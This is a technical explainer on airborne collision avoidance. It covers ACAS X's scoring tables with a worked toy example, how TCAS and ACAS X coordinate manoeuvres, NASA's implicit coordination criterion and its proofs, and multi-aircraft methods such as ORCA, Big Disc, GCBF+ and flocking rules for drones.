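ACAS X's sensors are imperfect, so they cannot determine the exact state in flight. For each action, the system averages the scores across several possible states, weighted by how likely each state is, and picks the action with the best average. It also adds some penalties during the flight, for example to discourage a descent near the ground.

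### A toy table

A much smaller version shows how the scores arise. It simplifies *Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, a textbook exercise with three actions: no advisory, climb and descend.

In this example, each step lasts 4 s and each level of height is 100 ft. An advisory moves the ownship up or down one level per step, which is 1,500 ft/min. In each step the intruder moves up or down one level, each with probability ¼, and otherwise stays at the same level. If the two aircraft are on the same level when they meet, they have a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which carries a penalty of 100. Each step with an advisory carries a penalty of 1.

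When one step is left and both aircraft are at the same height, the expected cost of no advisory is 50, because there is a 50% chance that the intruder stays at that height. If the ownship climbs, an NMAC happens only if the intruder also climbs, so the expected cost is 25 + 1 = 26.

Now go back one step. Climbing from the same height costs 1 immediately. After that, there is a ¼ chance that the aircraft are level again, a ½ chance that the ownship is one level above, and a ¼ chance that it is two levels above. The best scores for those situations with one step left are 26, 1 and 0, so climbing costs

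1 + ¼ × 26 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 8.

The computer does not have to list every possible future, because the scores for the later steps already include them. Repeating the calculation fills the table:

| Steps left | Ownship's position | No advisory | Climb | Descend | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same height | 50 | 26 | 26 | Climb or descend |
| 1 | One level above | 25 | 1 | 51 | Climb |
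| 1 | Two levels above | 0 | 1 | 26 | No advisory |
| 2 | Same height | 13.50 | 8 | 8 | Climb or descend |
| 2 | One level above | 7 | 1.25 | 14.50 | Climb |
| 2 | Two levels above | 0.25 | 1 | 8 | No advisory |
| 3 | Same height | 4.63 | 3.69 | 3.69 | Climb or descend |
| 3 | One level above | 2.69 | 1.44 | 5.63 | Climb |
| 3 | Two levels above | 0.44 | 1.06 | 3.69 | No advisory |
| 4 | Same height | 2.56 | 2.75 | 2.75 | No advisory |
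| 4 | One level above | 1.75 | 1.59 | 3.56 | Climb |
| 4 | Two levels above | 0.59 | 1.14 | 2.75 | No advisory |

The scores for an ownship below the intruder are the same, with climb and descend swapped.

With four steps left, the ownship should wait if it is level with the intruder but climb if it is one level above. Being level is more dangerous, but waiting is better there because there is a 50% chance that the intruder will drift up or down, which will make it clear which way to go. Katz and colleagues show the same pattern in a more detailed example. Their table also has a region just before impact with no advisory, because neither climbing nor descending would prevent the collision.

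ACAS X can work out the value of waiting because its scores include the chance to act later. TCAS II has no equivalent, because it projects each manoeuvre as though no further decision will follow. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports one set of simulated encounters in which the aircraft flew level and exactly 500 ft apart vertically, so they were in little danger. TCAS issued 14,912 alerts and ACAS X issued 9,919, about a third fewer.

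The quality of the table's advice depends on the penalties and probabilities used to compute it. If the penalty for an advisory in the toy example were 0.5 instead of 1, the best choice with four steps left and both aircraft at the same height would change to climbing or descending immediately. ACAS X's developers spent 15 months adjusting the real system, alternating between simulations and changes to the logic. They still had to judge how many unnecessary alerts to accept for a given gain in safety.

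Treating the intruder's movement as random is also a strong assumption, because an intruder with its own avoidance system does not move at random. If two aircraft using the toy table are at the same height, climbing and descending have equal scores, so both could climb. To prevent this, aircraft equipped with TCAS or ACAS X also send each other messages to agree on directions.

### The ACAS X family

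ACAS X comes in several versions for different aircraft. Drones often climb more slowly than airliners, so their versions use gentler vertical advisories and add turns. To choose a turn, ACAS Xu, one of the drone versions, uses seven variables, including the distance and direction to the intruder and both aircraft's speeds, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026). Its options are a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. Researchers have also tested advisories to change speed, but Katz and colleagues report that these help little when a collision is imminent.

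| Version | Intended aircraft | Advisories | US standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Airliners | Vertical | DO-385A (2023) |
| ACAS Xu | Large drones | Vertical and horizontal | DO-386 (2020) |
| ACAS sXu | Small drones | Vertical and horizontal | DO-396 |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters and air taxis | Vertical and horizontal | In development |

The standards for TCAS II and ACAS X specify the decision logic, as pseudocode for TCAS II and as computer code for ACAS X, so equipment from different manufacturers can make the same decisions. F3548 instead leaves the planning method to each company.

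Adoption of ACAS X has been slow. RTCA accepted it as the successor to TCAS in September 2018, and the FAA stopped taking applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022. But by September 2023 no manufacturer had applied for approval of ACAS Xa under the FAA's standard, according to the FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023). European rules did not yet allow airliners to use ACAS Xa in place of TCAS II, though regulators were working on a change.

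For large drones, the FAA's 2026 radar standard includes a class of equipment meant to support ACAS Xu. For small drones, *New Publication* announced a report by EUROCAE, the European standards body, on whether ACAS sXu would be feasible in the EU and compatible with U-space. Katz and colleagues expect TCAS to remain in service long after ACAS X arrives, so for many years aircraft using TCAS's hand-written rules will have to avoid aircraft using ACAS X's optimised tables.

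## How can two independently designed systems avoid clashing manoeuvres?

To stop two sensible manoeuvres from clashing, designers who cannot see each other's software have to agree on something in advance. They have five main options, which differ in how much they must share:

| Method | What the designers must share | What each can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Identical software | The whole program | Nothing that affects the manoeuvre |
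| Right-of-way rules | A rule for each type of encounter | How far and how fast to move |
| Negotiation | A message format, parts of flight plans, and a scale for scoring them | Which manoeuvres to offer |
| A message that forbids one direction | The message and a tie-break | How to choose among the remaining manoeuvres |
| A published criterion | A formula and a way to choose a side | Any method whose manoeuvres satisfy the formula |

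### Identical software

TCAS II is the main example of a shared program. An international committee met for many years to agree on its algorithm, and the specification runs to more than 700 pages. *A Criteria Standard for Conflict Resolution* (Muñoz, Butler and colleagues, 2010) cites an estimate that development cost $400 million in 2001 dollars over fifteen years. The paper adds that if regulators mandate a single algorithm, every improvement needs a new committee.

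Identical programs can also clash. Two aircraft using the toy table from the last section could both climb from the same height. Narkawicz and Muñoz (2011), in *State-Based Implicit Coordination and Applications*, found a less obvious failure in the simple formula for MVP, the method that pushes aircraft apart. This formula omits the correction for clipping the edge of the circle. In their example, one airliner is 5.5 nautical miles behind another, on almost the same track and flying twice as fast. Both carry out MVP's manoeuvres perfectly, yet they come within 4.85 nautical miles of each other, less than the required 5.

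### Right-of-way rules

Rules of the road require designers to share much less. But a rule such as "turn right when head-on" specifies a direction but not a distance, and designers may disagree about which encounters count as head-on.

Suppose two drones, A and B, approach each other at a slight angle and need 50 m of separation. A's software treats this as a head-on encounter, in which both drones should turn, so it moves A only 25 m to the right and leaves the rest to B. B's software treats it as a crossing encounter in which B has right of way, so B holds its course. They pass about 25 m apart, even though both designers interpreted the rules reasonably.

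### Negotiation

Two aircraft could instead settle the details by radio. Šišlák, Samek and Pěchouček (2008), in *Decentralized Algorithms for Collision Avoidance in Airspace*, simulated a scheme in which aircraft send their neighbours the next part of their flight plans. When two aircraft find a conflict, they:

1. work out alternative plans from seven options: left, right, up, down, faster, slower or no change;
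2. score each plan from 0 to 1 for how well it suits their own flight, for example in fuel or punctuality;
3. exchange the plans and scores;
4. consider every combination of one aircraft's plans with the other's, and discard those that would not postpone or prevent the collision;
5. choose the combination with the highest total score, or try larger manoeuvres if none is left.

Suppose drones A and B each give a score of 1 to holding course. A gives 0.9 to moving left, and B gives 0.8. The two drones' scores add up to 1.9 if only A moves and 1.8 if only B moves, so A moves. But A's designer could make its software report 0.7 instead of 0.9. The totals would then be 1.7 and 1.8, so B would have to move. The designers therefore need to trust each other's scores as well as use the same message format.

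Negotiation also requires time and a two-way link that can carry parts of flight plans. In Šišlák and colleagues' scheme, aircraft that run out of time to negotiate switch to another algorithm.

### A message that forbids one direction

TCAS and ACAS X need only a very short message to coordinate. Usually one aircraft detects the threat slightly before the other. If it chooses to climb, it sends the other aircraft the message "do not climb" and repeats it every second. The other aircraft's software then chooses its own advisory, which must tell the aircraft to descend or not to climb.

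Sometimes both aircraft choose to climb at the same moment. Each aircraft's transponder has an identifying address, and the aircraft with the higher address reverses its choice while the other keeps climbing. (In Katz and colleagues' simpler account, the aircraft with the lower address always chooses first.) If the encounter changes later, only the aircraft with the lower address can start a reversal, and the other follows.

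This works between very different programs. *Adaptive Stress Testing* points out that TCAS and ACAS X have identical inputs and outputs, although engineers derived their logic in completely different ways. When ACAS X receives the message, it adds a large penalty to the forbidden advisories. In the toy table, climbing and descending both have a cost of 8 when two steps are left and the aircraft are at the same height. A "do not climb" message would add a large penalty to climbing, so the aircraft would descend. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* accepts ACAS X as an alternative to the current version of TCAS II, with which it is fully interoperable.

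Turns are harder to coordinate than climbs. In a vertical encounter, one aircraft should always go up and the other down. But two aircraft that meet head-on should both turn right or both turn left, while an aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way from it. When two aircraft cross paths, the best combination is less clear. In ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, the aircraft leading the coordination therefore looks up its own turn in one table, then uses a second table to choose whether to send "do not turn left" or "do not turn right" to the other aircraft.

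Katz and colleagues note that two aircraft could do better by pooling all their sensor data and choosing the best joint manoeuvre, but this would need much more communication and computing. Even the short message needs a working link. If the message doesn't arrive, TCAS chooses as though the other aircraft had no avoidance system, and both aircraft may manoeuvre in the same direction.

### A criterion that any algorithm can meet

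Muñoz and colleagues at NASA proposed a method that needs no messages except the usual broadcasts of position and velocity. Regulators would publish a mathematical criterion, and designers could use any algorithm whose manoeuvres satisfy it. The aircraft would then make compatible choices without negotiating, which is called implicit coordination.

The criterion has to guarantee both independence, where the aircraft are safe if only one of them manoeuvres, and coordination, where they are safe if both manoeuvre at once. A method can have either property without the other. In the first example, where two drones met head-on, moving 50 m to either side was independent but not coordinated, because the drones collided if both moved east. Moving each drone 25 m to its right would be coordinated but not independent, because one drone moving alone would not create enough separation.

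Write *a* and *b* for the present velocities of A and B, and *a*′ and *b*′ for their new ones. Let *s* be A's position relative to B, and *R* the required separation. In the horizontal plane, A's new velocity satisfies the criterion if *w* = *a*′ − *b* meets the condition

*s*·*w* ≥ ε*k* det(*s*, *w*), where *k* = √(*s*·*s* − *R*²) / *R*.

Here det(*s*, *w*) means *s*ₓ*w*ᵧ − *s*ᵧ*w*ₓ, with *x* pointing east and *y* north. ε is +1 if both aircraft pass to their own left and −1 if both pass to their own right. A can check this condition without knowing *b*′, the velocity B is about to choose.

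Both aircraft must use the same ε. Muñoz and colleagues recommend calculating det(*s*, *v*) from the present relative velocity, *v* = *a* − *b*, and taking the opposite sign. B sees the same encounter with both vectors reversed. The two minus signs cancel, so

det(*s*, *v*) = det(−*s*, −*v*),

and B gets the same answer. If the result is exactly zero, both use +1.

Take the two drones from the last section, with B's track 20 m east of A's. A has *s* = (−20, −1,000) and *v* = (0, 30), so the result is −20 × 30 = −600. B has (20, 1,000) and (0, −30), which also gives −600. Both drones therefore use +1, and each passes to its own left.

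### Why two compliant manoeuvres fit together

Move everything in the criterion to one side and call it *L*:

*L*(*w*) = *s*·*w* − ε*k* det(*s*, *w*).

*L* is zero along the chosen edge of the conflict cone and negative everywhere inside it. A relative velocity with *L* of zero or more is therefore free of conflict. *L* is also linear, so the *L* of a sum of velocities equals the sum of their *L* values.

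Now suppose both drones manoeuvre. Their new relative velocity is

*a*′ − *b*′ = (*a*′ − *b*) + (*a* − *b*′) − (*a* − *b*),

because the extra terms cancel. Since *L* is linear,

*L*(*a*′ − *b*′) = *L*(*a*′ − *b*) + *L*(*a* − *b*′) − *L*(*a* − *b*).

The first term on the right is zero or more because A complies, and the second is zero or more because B complies. The drones are in conflict now, so *L*(*a* − *b*) is negative, and subtracting it adds a positive amount. The total is therefore positive, so the new relative velocity is outside the cone.

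For the two drones, dividing *L* by a positive constant gives *L* ≈ −*x* − 0.03*y*, where *x* and *y* are the east and north parts of A's velocity relative to B. Suppose A moves left at 1.5 m/s and B, with different software, moves left at 0.9 m/s:

| Who manoeuvres | A's velocity relative to B (m/s) | *L* | Distance when they pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 30) | −0.9 | 20 m |
| Only A | (−1.5, 30) | 0.6 | 70 m |
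| Only B | (−0.9, 30) | 0 | 50 m |
| Both | (−2.4, 30) | 1.5 | 100 m |

The last value of *L* is 0.6 + 0 − (−0.9) = 1.5. The criterion also rules out the earlier clash, in which A crossed to the far side of B's track. Crossing there would need 2.1 m/s to the right, for which *L* is −3, so A's software would have to reject it.

Narkawicz and Muñoz start from the same identity but argue by contradiction, so their proof also covers other safety goals. If the new relative velocity were still in conflict, adding the present relative velocity, which is also in conflict, would give another velocity in conflict. But this sum equals (*a*′ − *b*) + (*a* − *b*′), and adding these two velocities, which are on the same safe side of the cone, gives a third on that side. The new relative velocity must therefore be free of conflict. They checked their proofs with PVS, a computer proof assistant. The theorem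 assumes that the aircraft are in conflict but not yet too close, and that both use the same ε.

### What designers gain from the criterion

Each designer only has to prove that their own algorithm satisfies the criterion, and doesn't need to see anyone else's. Muñoz and colleagues also suggest using the criterion as a filter, so that an algorithm can propose several manoeuvres by any method but the aircraft flies only one that passes. The guarantee would still hold if one aircraft turned while the other changed speed.

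The criterion also extends to climbs and descents. The aircraft that would be higher when the two get too close horizontally must climb, and the other must descend. If one aircraft climbs while the other turns, the climbing aircraft might also turn in a way that cancels the other's turn. The combined criterion therefore allows a climbing aircraft to change its horizontal velocity only in a direction that helps keep the two apart.

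Under another criterion, aircraft that have already lost separation must move apart fast enough to regain the required distance within a set time. If the two drones are 30 m apart and have 10 s to get back to 50 m, the gap must widen at more than 2 m/s. If both comply, they regain separation within the shorter of their two time limits.

The designers still need to agree on how to choose a side, which Muñoz and colleagues consider as important as agreeing on the formula. The rule "always pass to the right" would be simpler than calculating det(*s*, *v*), but it can leave an aircraft with no suitable manoeuvre. In the example, passing to the right requires adding 2.1 m/s sideways, so a drone that can add only 1.5 m/s could not comply.

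NASA's *Airborne Coordinated Conflict Resolution and Detection (ACCoRD)* collects the proofs and several algorithms built on them, but warns that its software prototypes are unsuitable for real systems. The criterion is a proposal for a standard and has been used much less in practice than TCAS's messages.

### Sharing the work equally

NASA's criterion requires each aircraft to manoeuvre enough to resolve the conflict alone. This is safe but can be wasteful, since the drones in the table pass 100 m apart when they need only 50 m. Roboticists have developed methods that split the manoeuvre between the vehicles instead.

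Reciprocal velocity obstacles were designed to fix a problem with ordinary velocity obstacles. When two robots dodge each other, each may find that the other's new course makes its own old course safe again. Both return to their old courses, the conflict reappears, and they dodge again. With reciprocal velocity obstacles, each robot makes half the change needed to avoid a collision and assumes that the other will make the rest. It picks a velocity outside the ordinary velocity obstacle, then moves at the average of that velocity and its current one.

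Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) makes this more precise. Each robot finds the smallest change in relative velocity that would resolve the conflict, then makes at least half of that change. For the two drones, the smallest change is 0.9 m/s, so each moves left at 0.45 m/s and they pass 50 m apart.

If B holds its course instead, A's first manoeuvre leaves them 35 m apart. ORCA can recover if A keeps recalculating, because A makes up half of the remaining shortfall with each update. The shortfall goes from 30 m to 15 m, then 7.5 m, and falls below 1 m after five updates. But this takes time, and the required sideways speed rises as the drones get closer. A also cannot make up the shortfall if B keeps moving the wrong way just as fast.

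Two aircraft can split the required change unequally. Narkawicz and Muñoz prove that the aircraft are coordinated if their shares add up to the whole, and ORCA's equal split is one case of this. But the designers must agree on the shares. If A makes half the change and B, expecting A to be more agile, makes only a fifth, they cover 70% of the 30 m shortfall and pass 41 m apart instead of 50 m.

They must also measure the shares in the same way. Narkawicz and Muñoz tested an algorithm in which each aircraft turns just enough to rotate the relative velocity through half the required angle. Half the angle can provide less than half the required change in velocity, so two such turns may not be enough. In their example, the airliners are 10 nautical miles apart, need 5, and would pass 1.96 apart if neither manoeuvred:

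| Method | Closest distance if one manoeuvres | Closest distance if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Turn to the edge of the conflict cone | 5.00 nautical miles | 6.85 nautical miles |
| MVP's simple formula | 4.77 nautical miles | 6.83 nautical miles |
| Turn through half the required angle | 3.53 nautical miles | 4.07 nautical miles |

Two aircraft that both use MVP's simple formula can choose clashing manoeuvres, as in the overtaking example. But Narkawicz and Muñoz prove that an MVP aircraft is always compatible with one that turns to the edge of the cone, as long as both pass on the same side. This is because the turning aircraft resolves the whole conflict, and MVP only pushes the aircraft further apart.

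### From sudden changes to real turns

The proofs so far assume that aircraft change velocity instantly. This is a reasonable approximation when a conflict is 5 to 20 minutes away, but not when it is seconds away. *An Independent and Coordinated Criterion for Kinematic Aircraft Maneuvers* (Narkawicz, Muñoz and Hagen) therefore treats a turn as a series of small steps. In one example, each aircraft changes its heading by 3° every 10 seconds for a minute.

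Their criterion checks each step against the previous one, using the position the aircraft will have reached by then and assuming that the other aircraft holds its original course. If both aircraft comply, they never come closer than they would have if neither had manoeuvred, whether one manoeuvres or both do.

That guarantee is much weaker. For the two drones with tracks 20 m apart, it ensures a separation of at least 20 m, not the 50 m they need. If they are exactly head-on, they would have passed 0 m apart without manoeuvring, so it ensures no separation at all. In practice the manoeuvres may open a large gap, but the theorem does not establish how large.

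An early version of the criterion was also wrong. For aircraft already flying apart, it required only that each step of a turn kept them moving apart. Narkawicz and colleagues could not prove that this was safe, and eventually found a counterexample. Suppose two aircraft are 20 nautical miles apart and flying directly away from each other. Each then turns through 165°, one to its right and the other to its left. Every step takes each aircraft away from the other's original path, but because both have turned back, they collide after about 230 s. The final criterion has stricter conditions that rule this out.

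### When the aircraft see different encounters

Choosing a side by the sign of det(*s*, *v*) works only if both aircraft get the same sign, and a small error can reverse the sign when they are almost exactly head-on. In the drone example, an error of just over 0.6 m/s in the relative sideways speed is enough.

Suppose A receives data showing B drifting west at 0.7 m/s, when B is really flying due south. B is 20 m east of A's track, but this drift would carry it 23 m west in the 33 s before they pass. A therefore calculates that B will pass 3 m to its west and moves right, which is east, at 1.4 m/s. B uses its own actual velocity and moves left, which is also east, at 0.9 m/s. When they pass, A has moved 47 m and B 30 m, so they are only about 3 m apart. Without manoeuvres, they would have passed 20 m apart.

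The drones would recalculate as they approached, and might settle on the same side in time. But enlarging the required separation to allow for errors, as Muñoz and colleagues suggest, would not make them choose the same side. They would do so if they used the same data, even if the data were wrong. If both used data showing B drifting west, both would move right at 1.4 m/s and pass about 73 m apart. Each drone could therefore choose its side from the position and velocity it last broadcast, even if it has a better estimate of its own motion. Late or missing broadcasts could still leave the two with different data.

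Delay is a problem even with perfect data. If each drone can add at most 1.5 m/s sideways, it needs 20 s to add 30 m to the gap. The drones meet in 33 s, so after 13 s neither can satisfy NASA's criterion alone. For another 10 s they could still reach 50 m if both moved left at full speed, but under the criterion neither can rely on the other's help. The real deadline is earlier because the drones need time to accelerate.

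Unequal performance has a similar effect. If B can add only 0.5 m/s, it needs 60 s to add 30 m, so it cannot meet the criterion even at the start. A can still resolve the conflict alone, and B can safely help by moving left as fast as it can. But if A is equally slow, neither can meet the criterion, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Either a fixed passing side or a short message between the aircraft would solve some of these problems. "Always pass to the right" removes disagreements about the sign, but may require manoeuvres that some aircraft cannot make. A message with a tie-break also settles the side when the two aircraft have different data, as long as the radio link works. Narkawicz and colleagues suggest using implicit coordination even when aircraft can exchange messages, because it still works if a message is lost, provided both aircraft have accurate positions and velocities.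 All these proofs cover only two aircraft at a time, and assume that each either follows the criterion or holds its course.

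## Do two-aircraft guarantees hold when many aircraft meet?

Guarantees for two aircraft do not automatically extend to three or more. NASA's criterion makes two aircraft choose compatible manoeuvres, but a manoeuvre that avoids one aircraft can lead straight towards a third.

### One conflict becomes three

In the earlier example, drone A flies north, drone B flies south on a track 20 m to the east, and they must stay at least 50 m apart. Under NASA's criterion, each moves at least 30 m to its own left before they pass, so A moves 30 m west.

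Now suppose a third drone, C, flies north beside A, 60 m to its west. A and C are on parallel tracks, so they are not in conflict at first. But once A has moved 30 m west, they will be only 30 m apart. A and B both manoeuvred correctly as a pair, but A is now in conflict with C.

A cannot turn back without heading towards B, so suppose that C moves 20 m west instead. If drone D is 60 m west of C, D then has to move 10 m. The next drone in the row can stay where it is, because each 60 m gap had 10 m to spare. In a tighter row, the disturbance travels much further:

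| Distance between neighbouring tracks | Extra drones that must move |
|---|---|
| 80 m | 0 |
| 70 m | 1 |
| 60 m | 2 |
| 55 m | 5 |
| 52 m | 14 |

Engineers call this the domino effect. They measure it by simulating the same traffic with and without conflict resolution:

domino effect parameter = (conflicts with resolution / conflicts without it) − 1.

In the 60 m row there is one conflict if no aircraft manoeuvres and three if they do, so the parameter is 3/1 − 1 = 2. It can also be negative, because a manoeuvre sometimes removes a later conflict.

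A did not need to manoeuvre here, because B's 30 m move was enough on its own. If A and B split the move equally, as in ORCA, A would move only 15 m and only C would have to react, but A would then rely on B to move the other 15 m.

Researchers at Delft see the same pattern in simulated traffic. Ribeiro (2023), in *Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that geometric methods are very safe when two aircraft meet alone, but that in dense traffic, successive manoeuvres can make the airspace as a whole less safe. Aircraft change course unexpectedly to avoid each other, so the straight-line predictions that other aircraft use to plan their manoeuvres are more often wrong.

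The domino effect parameter is only a partial guide to safety because it counts conflicts, not losses of separation. Fewer conflicts do not always mean fewer losses of separation, as the solution-space method showed.

### Solving pairs and combining the answers

One remedy is to plan for all the aircraft jointly, but the number of combinations grows too fast. Ten aircraft with five possible actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions, but form only 45 pairs. Ong and Kochenderfer (2015) therefore split the problem into pairs, solved the two-aircraft problem in advance and combined the resulting scores during flight.

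In *Implicitly Coordinated Detect and Avoid Capability for Safe Autonomous Operation*, Balachandran, Muñoz and Consiglio note that this approach can handle uncertainty about how aircraft will move. But it relies on a communication network, and engineers would have to rework the model to include obstacles or no-fly zones. A joint plan also works only if every aircraft carries out its part.

Combining the scores can give the wrong answer even if the score for every pair is right. In the toy table from earlier, suppose two steps are left and the ownship is between two intruders, one a level below it and the other a level above. Against the lower intruder, the scores are costs of 1.25 for climbing, 7 for no advisory and 14.50 for descending. Against the upper intruder, the costs of climbing and descending are swapped. The table below compares the sum of these scores with the true cost, which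 comes from working backwards with both intruders in the model and a penalty of 100 for each NMAC.

| Action now | Sum of the two pair scores | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No advisory | 14 | 31.7 |
| Climb or descend | 15.75 | 20.6 |

The sum favours staying in the gap, but the ownship does better by leaving immediately. The pair scores are misleading because each is calculated as if the ownship could respond to that intruder alone in the next step. One score depends on a later climb and the other on a later descent, and the ownship cannot do both. Using the worse of the two scores instead of their sum leads to the same mistake. Splitting the problem into pairs is therefore an approximation, and its safety has to be tested in simulation.

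### Every aircraft computes every plan

NASA's 2017 method, by Balachandran and colleagues, avoids exchanging plans. Each aircraft works out what all the others will do by running the same calculation:

1. Put all the aircraft in the conflict in order of priority.
2. Choose a goal for each one, such as a point a fixed distance ahead.
3. Using a shared map of the airspace divided into cells, plan a path for the first aircraft, then the second, and so on. Each path must avoid the cells that earlier aircraft will be using at that time, and the cells around them.
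4. Fly the path calculated for the ownship.

If all the aircraft start with the same data, they get the same set of paths. The plan assumes they all move to their next cells at the same moment. Since real aircraft run early or late, each one checks before it enters a cell where paths cross. If another aircraft might be there, it hovers or circles in its own cell until the crossing cell is clear.

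Balachandran and colleagues demonstrated this in simulation with three aircraft, with and without a no-fly zone in the way. They argue that no two aircraft will lose separation if each can provably stay inside its assigned cells. Other researchers had already used a proof assistant to check key properties of the software for enforcing such boundaries, but this is not a machine-checked proof of the whole method.

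The argument assumes that every aircraft uses the method, can observe all the others, and agrees on which aircraft are involved, and that no aircraft joins partway through. If A counts C as involved and B does not, A and B may calculate different paths for all the aircraft. Designers can choose their own software for flying through the cells, but they must all use the same priority rule, map and path planner.

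### Roundabouts and private circles

In a roundabout manoeuvre, aircraft converging on one point all fly around a circle in the same direction and leave it on the far side, so no pair has to choose a passing side.

Early proofs covered only small groups. *Formal Verification of Distributed Aircraft Controllers*, by Loos, Renshaw and Platzer, describes one that covered up to four aircraft for a limited time and approximated curved flight with straight lines. Another covered three vehicles on fixed paths. Platzer, in *Quantified Differential Invariants*, called the appearance of new aircraft during a manoeuvre a "longstanding and essentially unsolved problem" for verification.

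In 2013, Loos and colleagues solved this problem for two types of controller by giving each aircraft a private circle. An aircraft's tightest turn has radius

*r* = *v* / Ω,

where *v* is its speed and Ω its maximum turn rate in radians per second. In the first design, Big Disc, each aircraft flies at the centre of an imaginary disc of radius 2*r*, which moves with it. The centres of two discs must stay at least

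2*r*₁ + 2*r*₂ + *p*

apart, where *p* is the required separation. If the discs get that close, both stop moving and the aircraft circle inside them. A newcomer only has to keep its own disc away from theirs, and doesn't need to know why they are circling.

The second design, Small Discs, halves the radius and puts the disc to the left or right of the aircraft. An aircraft in normal flight can switch its disc to the other side if there is room. Two aircraft could switch into the same space at once, so aircraft have to take turns switching.

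Both results are computer-checked theorems that hold for any number of aircraft. They assume the aircraft fly at constant speed in a flat plane, start with enough room and always follow the rules. In the model, aircraft also react at the exact moment their discs get too close, with no sensor errors or radio delays.

These theorems allow aircraft to use different software. Loos and colleagues left many choices open in the model, such as how to steer inside a large disc, and proved that every permitted choice is safe. Designers therefore have to agree only on the rules for the discs, which makes this result the nearest many-aircraft equivalent of NASA's two-aircraft criterion.

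The guarantee uses a lot of airspace. If a drone flies at 15 m/s and can turn at 0.5 radians (29°) per second, its turning radius *r* is 30 m. With a minimum separation of 50 m, the centres must be 170 m apart under Big Disc and 110 m apart under Small Discs. Since the area needed grows with the square of the distance, each drone takes up about 12 times as much airspace under Big Disc, and 5 times as much under Small Discs, as it would with the 50 m minimum alone. The theorems also don't show that any aircraft will reach its destination, because they would still hold if aircraft in a crowded sky circled until they ran out of fuel.

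### Barrier functions on a graph

A control barrier function is a formula, *h*, that scores how safe a situation is. A score of zero or more means that the aircraft are within a safe set. If *h*′ is the rate at which the score changes, the aircraft must keep

*h*′ + α*h* ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. The score may therefore fall quickly when it is high, but must fall more slowly as it approaches zero. If it starts above zero, it is always at least *h*(0)*e*^(−α*t*), so it never reaches zero.

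If two drones must stay at least 50 m apart, *h* could be their distance minus 50 m. If α is 0.1 per second, they may close at up to 10 m/s when they are 150 m apart, but only 1 m/s at 60 m.

Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) extended this idea to groups in *GCBF+*. They treat the aircraft as points on a graph, with links between those close enough to sense each other. Each aircraft has a score that depends on its neighbours. A neighbour at the edge of sensing range has no effect on the score, so the score doesn't jump when aircraft enter or leave that range. They proved that if every aircraft satisfies the condition and starts in the safe set, a group of any size stays safe.

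An aircraft cannot satisfy this condition alone, because *h*′ depends on how its neighbours move. If A backs away from B at 2 m/s and B approaches at 13 m/s, the distance shrinks at 11 m/s, which exceeds the 10 m/s limit at 150 m. Zhang and colleagues handle this by training one neural network to choose every aircraft's actions and another to calculate *h*. The condition then holds in flight only if the neighbours use the same policy as in training.

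The theorem covers any *h* and policy that satisfy the condition, but nobody has proved that the trained networks do. Zhang and colleagues say a proof would be difficult, if not impossible. They trained the networks on 8 simulated agents and tested them on up to 1,024. With more than 1,000 agents, over 80% avoided every collision during a run. The agents reached their goals less often as the space became more crowded, probably because they blocked one another. In a hardware test, six small drones swapped places 32 times without colliding.

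Zhang and colleagues also tested a controller that treats its neighbours' current velocities as constant, as many geometric methods do. It did worse than GCBF+ in every setting, and its performance fell sharply as the number of agents rose, because the neighbours were manoeuvring too.

Later work relaxes some of these limits. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025) adapts the method for agents whose equations of motion are unknown. In *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion*, Eappen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) add a central planner that spreads out the agents' routes, and GCBF+ then controls each agent along its route. They report that this works for at least 32 agents, but they left obstacles out of those tests because GCBF+ is known to get stuck around them. *Distributed Safety Critical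 Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (2026) deals with neighbours whose control inputs are unknown, which is closer to the case of drones from different makers.

### Borrowing from flocks

Birds in a flock also avoid one another without a controller. Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, adapted models of flocking to drones that are going to different places. Each drone broadcasts its position, velocity and destination several times a second, and chooses its velocity by adding three terms:

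velocity = repulsion + friction + self-drive.

Repulsion pushes a drone away from others that are too close. Friction brings its velocity closer to that of a neighbour that threatens to collide with it, which damps sudden swerves. Self-drive takes it towards its destination while avoiding its neighbours' velocity obstacles. The researchers tuned the settings by simulated evolution.

A collision meant two drones coming within 3 m of each other. With 100 simulated drones at 8 m/s in a square 275 m wide, the rules made collisions about 2,500 times rarer than if the drones had ignored one another. Arrivals also peaked at this density, at almost two drones per second. In a larger square, each drone flew faster and collisions almost disappeared, but fewer drones arrived per second because the traffic was sparser. A limit on density therefore improves safety but reduces capacity.

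Balázs and colleagues then simulated up to 5,000 drones at the same density. The drones made progress just as quickly, and the researchers call the method scalable. But with 50 times as many drones, there were about 270 times as many collisions, so each drone's risk of collision was about five times higher.

They also flew 100 real drones at 6 m/s in two layers, inside a circle 250 m wide. None collided. In the 400 s of flight that they analysed, drones came within 3 m of each other a few times but never closer than 1.5 m. The average speed towards the destination was 3.57 m/s, compared with 3.52 m/s in a matching simulation.

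All of this evidence comes from simulations and one field experiment, and no theorem supports it. The drones can differ in speed and priority, but Balázs and colleagues expect the benefits only "as long as the common rules are followed by everyone".

### Structuring the airspace

Regulators could also arrange the traffic so that fewer aircraft meet, without changing the avoidance software. They could, for example, assign each range of headings to its own altitude layer. With three layers, aircraft heading between north and 120° would share one layer.

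A simple calculation shows why this should help. If aircraft fly level at the same speed, with random positions and headings, the number of conflicts in a layer grows with the square of the number of aircraft. Three layers with a third of the traffic each have a third of the conflicts in total. Aircraft in the same layer also head in similar directions and close on one another about half as fast, which roughly halves the number again. This leaves 17% of the original conflicts with three layers, and 6% with five.

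The benefit was smaller in simulation. Balázs and colleagues found that going from one layer to three reduced collision risk and let more drones through when traffic was heavy, but going from three to five helped much less. The base layer became the bottleneck because all the drones still had to start and finish in the same places on it.

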